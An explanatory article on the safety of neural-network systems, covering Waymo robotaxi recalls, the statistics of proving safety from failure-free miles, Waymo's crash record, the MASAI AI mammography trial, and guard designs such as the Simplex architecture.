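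Zillow has not published the models behind its offers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the loss came from the neural network, other forecasting methods or managers' decisions. Zillow's price forecasts were wrong, and it had bought too many homes to absorb the error. A company using a conventional statistical model could have lost money in the same way.

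## Driverless cars and situations nobody listed in advance

Zillow's models at least had a well-defined task, because every house that sells has a price. Developers of driverless cars cannot define their task as precisely, because cars keep encountering situations that nobody listed in advance. Waymo's robotaxis have driven past stopped school buses, into flood water and into freeway construction zones, and the company discovered each problem only after releasing the software.

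For each fault, Waymo filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. In such a filing, the manufacturer describes the defect, the repair and the events that led to the recall. In these recalls, Waymo changed the software or the rules about where and when the cars may drive. Waymo owns all the cars, so no customer had to bring one in.

### Perception and priorities

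*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) describes the standard design of a self-driving system as four stages: sensing, perception, planning and control. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the scene, such as a list of objects, and planning uses that description to decide where the car should go. A car may therefore pass a stopped school bus because perception missed the bus, or because planning gave another goal priority over waiting.

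Errors in perception and errors in priorities need different fixes. If the software misses an object, developers can add training examples or another sensor. If its priorities are wrong, better perception won't help, so developers have to change how it weighs one goal against another.

Outsiders often cannot tell which stage failed, and rarely whether the faulty part was a neural network. Waymo left the "Description of the cause" field blank on all three recall forms. It explains some causes elsewhere in the forms but does not identify any component as a network. Perception generally relies on networks, but the car's priorities may come from hand-written rules, training or both. The recalls are evidence about driving systems that contain networks, but they do not prove that a network made the mistake.

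### School buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found the incident through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known case of the defect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). NHTSA began investigating on October 17 after media reports that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a school bus close to where students were getting off, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

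Waymo's engineers traced the fault that month to two features of the software. One was an older feature that stops the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The other was a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, which Waymo had included in its August 20 release and deployed widely in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to get out of the way.

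The cars had detected the buses, since they were stopping for them. The failure came from a wrong prediction combined with a wrong priority. To see how the two can interact, suppose a simplified planner assigns a penalty of 10 to blocking a priority vehicle and a penalty of 4 to passing a stopped school bus. If p is the estimated probability that the car is blocking a priority vehicle, waiting has an expected penalty of 10p, so the car drives on whenever p is above 0.4. Before an update, p might be 0.1 in a typical encounter, and the car waits. If the update raises p to 0.6, the car passes the bus, even though the penalty for passing it hasn't changed. Waymo has not published its planner, so these numbers are only an illustration.

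A developer who tested the older feature before August would have found nothing wrong with it, but a complete theory of failure would have predicted how the August update would change the feature's effects.

Waymo decided on October 30 to issue a repair outside its normal release schedule and updated all the affected cars between November 5 and 17. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. In the example, this amounts to raising the penalty for passing the bus above 10, so that the car stays stopped whatever the value of p. Waymo also mentions other improvements around school buses but does not say whether it corrected the predictions. On December 2, its safety board reviewed the problem, including data on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to conduct a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew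 of 12 citations related to the defect and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, was already complaining that the repair had not worked. In a letter of November 20, it reported five violations since Waymo had written to it on November 5, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were traveling to and from school, and Waymo refused. On November 24, NHTSA asked the company about 19 incidents in Austin and whether it had fixed the software (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo said it believed its cars were now better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By mid-January, School Transportation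 News put Austin's count at 24.

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students, and the software prompted a remote worker to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November repair could not prevent this, because a penalty for passing a school bus with active signals, however large, has no effect if the software has the wrong information about the signals. Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop, which gives some support to Waymo's negative view of human drivers.

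On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA treats the total as confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026), but it must include many reports beyond those Austin had made public by January, because only about five of Austin's 24 violations came after the repair.

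The repair could have helped even if most incidents came after it. The first known incident happened only eight weeks before the update was finished, while the query came nearly a year after the update. If there had been 10 incidents in those eight weeks and 15 in the next 40, most would have come after the repair, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by 70%. To estimate the real change, NHTSA would also need to know how often the cars met stopped school buses in each period.

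Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is useful evidence of improvement in places like Austin, where buses may carry cameras that record passing vehicles, but weaker evidence elsewhere. The period also includes the summer vacation.

### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down before driving in. This happened in San Antonio, Texas, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping on faster roads after detecting a potentially impassable flood.

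This looks like a wrong priority, because the car detected the hazard and continued anyway. But perception may also have contributed, since the surface of water doesn't show its depth and Waymo says only that the software detected "potentially untraversable" water. Stopping on a fast road is also risky, because another vehicle may hit the car from behind. Slowing down is a reasonable response to a large puddle, so the software may have given too little weight to the possibility that the water was deep.

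On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain, which defines where and when they can operate. It used weather rules and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This first repair did not change how the cars responded to flood water. Such restrictions are quick to make and require no retraining, but someone has to predict where the water will be. When Waymo filed the recall on May 6, it was still developing a final remedy, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing one.

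The restrictions do not seem to have been enough. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone, and on April 19 five more did the same. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars did not recognize the signs, so these were failures of perception. Road crews had planned the closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better information about such closures.

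On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into closed lanes. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. It does not say which error affected which car. The software could make the first error because an empty closed lane can appear to be the safest way around an obstacle. One passenger whose car entered a construction zone that month told CBS News that the car had sped up despite the signs and lights, and that he had expected to die.

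Waymo paused freeway driving again and, on June 8, decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The repair addressed both possible causes by improving the software's recognition of construction zones and giving more weight to avoiding them relative to other hazards. It also made the car slow down if the software detected that it might already be in one. This change is the most general because it can limit the damage when the first two fail, provided the software eventually detects the zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more help available from remote staff. It began updating the cars on June 16, resumed some freeway driving on June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

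More cars entered closed lanes in the fall. Waymo's later recall filing lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another that tried to pass police vehicles slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. The DMV said these incidents followed an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo had made after May.

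Waymo then stopped freeway service in all its markets. This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On November 19, Waymo filed another recall, this time over closed freeway lanes. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, its whole driverless fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. It said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

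### Rare combinations of ordinary conditions

The other recall Waymo filed on November 19 followed a collision on May 8, 2026, at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signaled it to. According to AutoSpies, passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating its cars to address this problem on November 6.

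This sequence combines ordinary events: a police officer directs traffic, a vehicle blocks the view, and a large object hides cross-traffic. The car did stop, so it would have passed a test in which the officer stayed visible. To find the fault beforehand, a tester would have had to think of hiding the officer after the signal and then sending another vehicle through the intersection.

Developers try to anticipate such cases by listing scenarios and testing the car on each, but the lists quickly become too long. Suppose there are 30 ordinary conditions, such as heavy rain, a stopped bus or an officer in the road, and each occurs independently on 1% of trips. They form 4,060 sets of three. Any one set occurs about once in a million trips, so after a million test trips about 37% of the sets, or 1,500, would not have occurred. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, in which its fleet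 would encounter some set of three about 2,000 times.

There are 27,405 sets of four conditions, and each occurs about once in 100 million trips. A fleet of this size would take nearly four years, on average, to encounter a particular set, but it would encounter some set of four about 137 times a week.

Real conditions are not independent. Heavy rain makes floods, crashes and road closures more likely at the same time, so some combinations are much more common than this calculation suggests. Developers can test those first. But the calculation also leaves out the software's features and the order of events, which mattered at the intersection. In the school-bus case, the dangerous combination was a stopped bus, an old rule and a new prediction method, and a list of road conditions could not have included the rule or the method.

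Formal hazard analysis has the same difficulty. Pavlitska and colleagues applied a standard automotive method to perception networks, assessing for each weakness how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could regain control. For poor generalization, they identified the hazard as failing to detect objects in unseen conditions, which could cause a fatal injury. Their safety goal is reliable detection in "previously unseen driving scenarios". This goal describes the problem correctly but doesn't specify which scenarios to test.

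They recommend more varied training data and detectors for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning kinds of input not represented in the training data. Such a detector might flag a strange vehicle, but it is less likely to flag a scene that combines a police officer, a passing truck and an intersection when the network has seen each of them separately thousands of times. Their analysis also concentrates on perception, so it would not cover a car that correctly detects a school bus or a flood and then drives on.

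### Why one repair does not predict the next failure

When engineers find a fatigue crack in a bridge, they can use theory to calculate the stress that caused it, then inspect every other joint under similar stress before another fails. Waymo's engineers can establish why a car passed a school bus, but they have no comparable quantity for predicting where else the same software will go wrong. They have to judge how widely to define the problem, and so how much to repair.

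Waymo's attempts to fix its cars' freeway driving show how hard that judgment is. In April, the company focused on closures that road crews had planned, and in May its cars drove between cones into closed lanes. In June, it defined the problem as construction zones, and by November the recall covered closed freeway lanes in general. The car that tried to pass the police in San Francisco encountered officers holding back traffic, not a construction zone or a permanently closed lane. Each definition covered the incidents Waymo already knew about, but cars kept getting into related situations. Waymo has not explained publicly whether the fall incidents had the same causes as those in May.

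Changing priorities can also create new errors. If the software gives more weight to staying out of construction zones, it gives relatively less to other hazards. That is usually right, but if a truck sheds its load just ahead, an empty closed lane may be the safest place to go. Developers can make the ranking depend on the situation, but then they have to anticipate those situations, which was the original problem.

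A mistake in a shared driving system can appear in many places at once, as it can when lenders use the same model. Five cars drove into construction zones in Phoenix on one day, and seven did so in the Bay Area on another. Human drivers also ignore signs, but a software update can give every car in a fleet the same new fault overnight. A successful repair reaches the whole fleet within weeks, which is faster than every human driver could be retrained.

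Waymo describes recalls as a standard part of improving its technology, and says its cars have far fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. That claim could be true even if the cars keep failing in unexpected ways, as long as the failures are rare or mostly harmless. None of the school-bus violations in the 2025 recall or the freeway incidents behind the California ban involved a collision. Waymo's school-bus filing also notes that the sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working while the cars drove past. Those sensors reduce the danger of passing a bus illegally, but a child who steps out from in front of the bus may leave the car too little room to stop.

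## What trials and failure-free miles can prove

Waymo supports its claim that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do by counting crashes and miles, which requires no theory of its software. Clinical trials in medicine similarly compare what happens to patients with and without a treatment, whether or not anyone knows how the treatment works. Both methods can justify considerable confidence in an opaque system, but mainly in its average performance under the conditions observed.

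### Miles without a failure

Suppose a car is involved in deaths at a constant rate of λ per mile, and what happens in one mile has no effect on the next. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−λn). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a run so long that a car with rate λ would complete it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

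n = −ln(1 − C) / λ

At 95% confidence, the numerator is almost exactly 3. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applied the formula to the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough for the same comparison.

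These figures are minimums, because they assume no failures during the test. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as safe as human drivers.

Bloomfield and Rushby think the public will expect driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Showing a hundredfold improvement would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. Waymo (2026) reports that its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, covering that distance would take about 130 years.

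The 95% confidence in these figures is not the chance that the cars are safer than human drivers, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

### What prior confidence adds

For a system about which nobody knows anything in advance, Bloomfield and Rushby give a simple rule: after n hours without a failure, the chance of another n hours without one is about 50–50. One way to derive this is to treat all failure rates as equally likely before the test. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance of surviving a further m hours as

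n / (n + m)

When m equals n, this probability is one half. For a 95% chance, the test would have to last 19 times as long as the period it is meant to cover. Even for a 50% chance, supporting the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take about 10⁹ hours of testing, or 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the testing would still take more than a century.

Aircraft makers can do better because they know a lot about a system before they test it. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with test results. The assessor states a probability that the system has no dangerous faults, based on how engineers designed and checked it. The assessor does not have to say how serious any faults would be, because the method assumes whatever would make the conclusion most pessimistic.

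A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown up in the test, and an extremely rare one would probably stay hidden in the next period too. The worst case lies between the two. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, give an example in which the assessor is 90% sure that there are no faults and wants to predict a period five times as long as the test. The worst possible fault has about a 69% chance of staying hidden during the test. The chance of no failure in the longer period is then

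(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69⁶) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69) ≈ 0.94

The formula behind the 50–50 rule would give only 17%. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the benefit of strong prior confidence as roughly tenfold, meaning that n hours without failure make another 10n hours likely.

Engineers can therefore release a system in stages, which they call bootstrapping. An aircraft system may need to run for 10⁹ hours over its lifetime, but the first few copies might run for only 10⁵ hours in their first year. With the tenfold benefit, 10⁴ hours of testing would support that first year. If nothing goes wrong, the first year's operation then supports more hours of operation in the second.

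How far ahead a safe record supports confidence depends on how much driving comes next. With the same 90% prior confidence, one safe year supports confidence in about five more if the fleet stays the same size. If the operator adds the same number of vehicles every month, total driving grows with the square of time, and Bishop and colleagues find that the support lasts only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, further years. Waymo's total grew from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million six months later, and at that pace even a long safe record supports confidence for only a short period ahead.

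### Whether a neural network qualifies

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this method applies to systems with learned components, because the prior confidence is supposed to come from near-complete understanding of the design, which nobody has for a neural network. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states more definitely that nobody can expect driving software to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning.

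Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore replace "no faults" with a less demanding assumption. The assessor states a probability θ that the car already meets an ambitious target rate, ε. For a run without deaths, their result can be rearranged as

n = ln[ (C / (1 − C)) × ((1 − θ) / θ) ] / (λ − ε)

Here C is the probability, after the test, that the rate is below λ. Zhao and colleagues set ε at one-hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who is 90% sure that the car meets this target starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to roughly double them, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who is 10% sure needs 476 million. At 50%, the formula gives about 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure.

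The saving of about 200 million miles therefore comes from the prior belief, and someone has to justify it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could rest on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can check by conventional means. A death undermines even a strong prior belief. In one example, an assessor with 90% prior confidence who has seen one death needs 3.88 billion miles to support a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles. An assessor who treated all rates as equally likely would need 1.15 billion.

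All these calculations assume that the software stays the same. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that any change to the code invalidates the mileage evidence. Zhao and colleagues still count the old miles, but how much they count depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. The new version needs no further testing if the assessor is certain, about 19 million more miles if the assessor is 99% sure, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% sure. For a neural network, 99% certainty is hard to justify, because retraining can introduce new errors. The same calculations apply when a company takes the same car to a new city.

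Another assumption is that every mile is an independent test. If a car drives down the same quiet street a thousand times and its software reacts in much the same way each time, those trips provide much less evidence than trips down a thousand different streets.

The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's planned movement. A log might show four errors in 50,000 decisions without recording whether each was an unnecessary intervention or a missed danger. Salako and Muhammad prove that assessors who try to use such records cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

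### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles with the number expected if people had driven the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences it publishes.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
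| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. A count of three is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average between about 0.6 and 8.8. Even 8.8 would be about 85% below the human benchmark, if that benchmark is right.

The record provides much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo includes them in the first row but does not report them separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over this distance. Even if Waymo had recorded no deaths, the distance would be just short of the 275 million miles that their formula requires.

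The benchmark also covers only surface streets, leaving out freeways because Waymo has driven relatively few miles on them. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about freeway driving, which was involved in two of Waymo's 2026 recalls. The driving compared also includes hardly any snow, since Waymo's five areas get little of it. The human figures cover all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so beating that average does not establish that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

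Waymo also tries to make the comparison fair by using local crash rates and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Location matters because the human rate of serious-injury crashes is about four times as high in its San Francisco benchmark as in its Phoenix one. Waymo adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that human drivers do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

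The company chose these methods and wrote the analysis, so independent checks are important. It publishes its data for others to reanalyze, and the crashes come from reports that federal rules require. But when the company cannot get a police report in time, it lists the crash's severity as unknown. Only three serious crashes are confirmed, so if five more proved serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 86%.

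*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites a study by researchers including Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. The study found that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than human drivers' rate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with newer human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The reinsurance company Swiss Re carried out that study with Waymo, so it was not fully independent, but claims are a different source of data from crash reports.

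Jang's own analysis covers every company that reports driverless crashes. It compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, not how often they crash. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In rear-end collisions, the driverless car was usually the one hit.

Jang also found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car, with nobody inside to injure. In this part of the analysis, 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human-driven ones, and empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap. Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car has passengers. Airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of Waymo's advantage.

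Together, these studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes on surface streets than the average human driver. They do not establish how safe the current software is, because Waymo pools crashes from all its software versions. Recent versions have driven more of the miles, but each version has too few crashes to be studied separately.

### How a good average hides a specific failure

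Suppose a certain condition, such as a police officer disappearing behind a truck, makes up a share p of all miles. If the crash rate is r in ordinary conditions and k times higher in this one, the overall rate is

(1 − p)r + pkr = r[1 + p(k − 1)]

With p = 0.00001 and k = 1,000, the overall rate is only 1% higher than r, so the average would hide a thousandfold increase in danger. Waymo's cars would have driven about 2,700 of their 271.3 million miles in this condition. If the rate of serious crashes there were a thousand times the fleet's overall rate, the expected number in those miles would be 0.03, and the most likely number would be zero. At the same multiple, about two of the 183 crashes with any injury would have happened there, and an analyst would have no obvious reason to connect them.

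If a storm or a move to a new city raised p to 0.001, the overall crash rate would double with no change to the software.

Breaking the figures down by type of crash helps somewhat. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer when one vehicle runs into the back of another. *CUBICS* (2026) describes reliability methods that allow the failure rate to depend on conditions, instead of assuming a single rate. But testers then need enough miles in each condition. To show with 95% confidence that serious crashes are less than a thousand times as frequent in the rare condition, they would need to drive about 271,000 miles in it without a serious crash. They would have to drive about 27 billion miles to encounter that many by chance. In practice, they would therefore have to stage the condition on a test track or in a simulator, which they can do only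 for conditions they have thought of.

### A randomized trial of mammography software

Waymo's analysts have to adjust for differences in where their cars and human drivers travel. A randomized trial avoids most such adjustments because it assigns the new treatment at random, which makes large groups alike on average.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, is a strong example of a trial that tested a deep-learning system. In 2021 and 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms (breast X-rays). In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

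Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that screening found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 in the control group, a 29% higher detection rate. Radiologists in the AI group made 44% fewer readings, and the share of women who had false alarms was almost the same in both groups (1.5% and 1.4%).

Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, since some of the extra cancers would never have caused symptoms. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that the AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of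 0.65 to 1.18.

The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method as no worse if the whole interval was below 1.20, so the method passed narrowly. The result does not show that the software reduces interval cancers, because the interval also includes an increase of 18%. The trial also did not measure whether fewer women died.

This is still much better evidence than a high score on a test set. If Transpara had learned a misleading cue and given low scores to many women with cancer, some of those cancers would probably have appeared later as interval cancers. The trial can detect this kind of harm without anyone knowing what the cue is. It also tests the software together with the radiologists who use it.

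But the result is an average, like Waymo's. A group making up 1% of the women in the AI arm would contain about 530 people and be expected to have fewer than one interval cancer. Even at three times that rate, the expected number would be about 2.5, too few to notice. The trial also used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, so it can't show whether the software would do as well elsewhere.

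### The comparison with medicines

If a trial can show that software works, it may not matter that nobody can explain it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors should care more about whether researchers have carefully tested a system's accuracy for a particular use than about whether anyone can explain its output. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and nobody is sure how lithium stabilizes mood. London adds that medical theories have often been wrong, so a convincing explanation can make an ineffective treatment look sound.

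*On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks* (Scherer, 2017) similarly compares opaque AI systems to poorly understood drugs. Edward Jenner developed a smallpox vaccine in the 1790s, about a century before anyone discovered viruses. Scherer argues that society manages the risk of such drugs by requiring extensive tests before sale, and that opaque AI systems need rigorous testing too. He does not expect regulators to treat AI as strictly as drugs, and he warns that expensive tests would favor the largest companies.

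The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain is more worried about the long-term effects. In *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), he says people take on "intellectual debt" when they use something that works without knowing why. Each such decision may be reasonable, but the debt accumulates. Doctors who do not know how two drugs work may learn only by trial and error that the drugs are dangerous together. The number of combinations to check grows quickly, as it does with road conditions. Zittrain expects the same difficulty when one AI system's output becomes another's input.

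Zittrain's objection limits how far London's argument extends but does not refute it, because London is defending the use of one well-tested system for a stated purpose. Separate trials of a program that reads scans and another that ranks patients by urgency would not show what happens when a hospital connects them. Scherer's example from finance is the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices briefly collapsed. As far as he knew, the designers of the trading programs involved understood their own algorithms, but nobody could predict how the programs would interact.

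The comparison with medicines also fails because a developer can retrain a network at any time after its trial, whereas a drug's active molecule stays the same. The MASAI trial finished enrolling women in December 2022, and its main result appeared more than three years later. A hospital that buys a newer version of the software needs some reason to think the result still applies. Regulators have rules for updates to approved devices.

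Drugs can have problems in new populations too, but pharmacologists often know which differences matter. For example, they can expect trouble when a patient with poor kidney function takes a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. A network's accuracy can depend on things that no doctor would think to ask about, such as the metal markers and scanner settings that caused errors in the chest X-ray classifiers.

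Software errors are also more likely to affect many people at once. MASAI's confidence interval treats each woman's result as independent, so it would not cover a later update that misread every image from one brand of scanner. A clinic using that brand could miss cancers in many women before the first interval cancers appeared, which might take months.

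## Independent safeguards around the network

A trial may miss an error that affects every patient scanned on one brand of machine, but a clinic can add software that stops some of these errors from reaching anyone. Medical image files usually record which scanner took the picture, so a short conventional program could withhold the network's result whenever the scanner was not part of the trial. A programmer could write it from a list of the trial's scanners, without a theory of the network. Such a program is a guard, a separate and usually simpler component that checks a network's output and can block or replace it.

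### Guarding the network or trusting it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches to assurance. In the "dependability" approach, engineers trust the network as little as possible and surround it with components they understand. In the "trustworthiness" approach, they try to justify confidence in the network itself through careful training, automated examination and restrictions built into the model.

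Guarding is attractive mainly because it lets engineers make strong claims about a whole system while assuming very little about the network. For example, a drone might be safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. Retraining the network changes neither system, so the evidence that the guard works remains valid. Engineers used similar methods before deep learning, when they had to include commercial software of uncertain quality in critical systems.

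*Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, argues for independent safeguards using the example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve keeps the pressure from getting that high, even in a tank with thinner walls. Improving a network's accuracy is like thickening the walls, because it makes errors less common but those that remain can do as much harm as before.

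Simple guards detect only a few hazards, which is the reason to work on the network itself. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that needed 37 categories to classify 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. Emergency braking would not have made Waymo's cars wait for school buses either, because the road ahead of them was clear. A network that perceives the whole scene can detect danger earlier and respond less abruptly.

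Bloomfield and Rushby think both approaches are necessary because a guard on a public road has to detect where other people are, which is hard without a network. They propose layers, in which guards that use networks have simpler guards of their own, ending with one that engineers can verify by conventional means. They still prefer to rely on the guards. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that a language model has a huge number of defects, each of them rare, so further training is necessary but will never remove them all.

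### The Simplex architecture

Engineers originally devised the Simplex architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. (A controller is the component that decides how a machine moves.) Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, apply it to neural networks. It has three parts:

- A high-performance controller, in this case a neural network, is normally in charge. Nobody assumes that it is safe.
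- A safe controller does something more limited, such as bringing the vehicle to a halt, and is simple enough for engineers to verify.
- A safety monitor repeatedly checks the state of the machine and determines which controller's commands reach the motors and brakes.

The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent an accident. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, this depends on the stopping distance:

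stopping distance = vτ + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, τ is the delay before the brakes take effect, and a is the deceleration. At 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car travels 10 m before it starts braking and another 33.3 m before it stops, for a total of 43.3 m.

A monitor that switched at exactly 43.3 m could be too late, because it checks only at intervals. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds, and the network might accelerate the car at up to 3 m/s² between checks. By the next check, the car could be 2 m closer and moving at 20.3 m/s, and would then need 44.5 m to stop. The monitor should therefore switch if the obstacle is within 46.5 m.

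If the obstacle is 47 m away at one check, the network stays in control. At a steady 20 m/s, the obstacle is 45 m away at the next check, so the monitor disconnects the network and the safe controller brakes. The car stops 1.7 m short of the obstacle. This calculation does not use the network's weights, and the result is a worst-case claim because it holds for every command the network could give within the acceleration limit.

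The claim still depends on assumptions about the road and the sensors. On a wet road where the car can slow down at only 3 m/s², a car that brakes 45 m from the obstacle would still hit it at almost 14 m/s (about 31 mph). Engineers could assume the road is always wet, but then the switching distance would rise to about 81 m and the car would brake unnecessarily on dry days.

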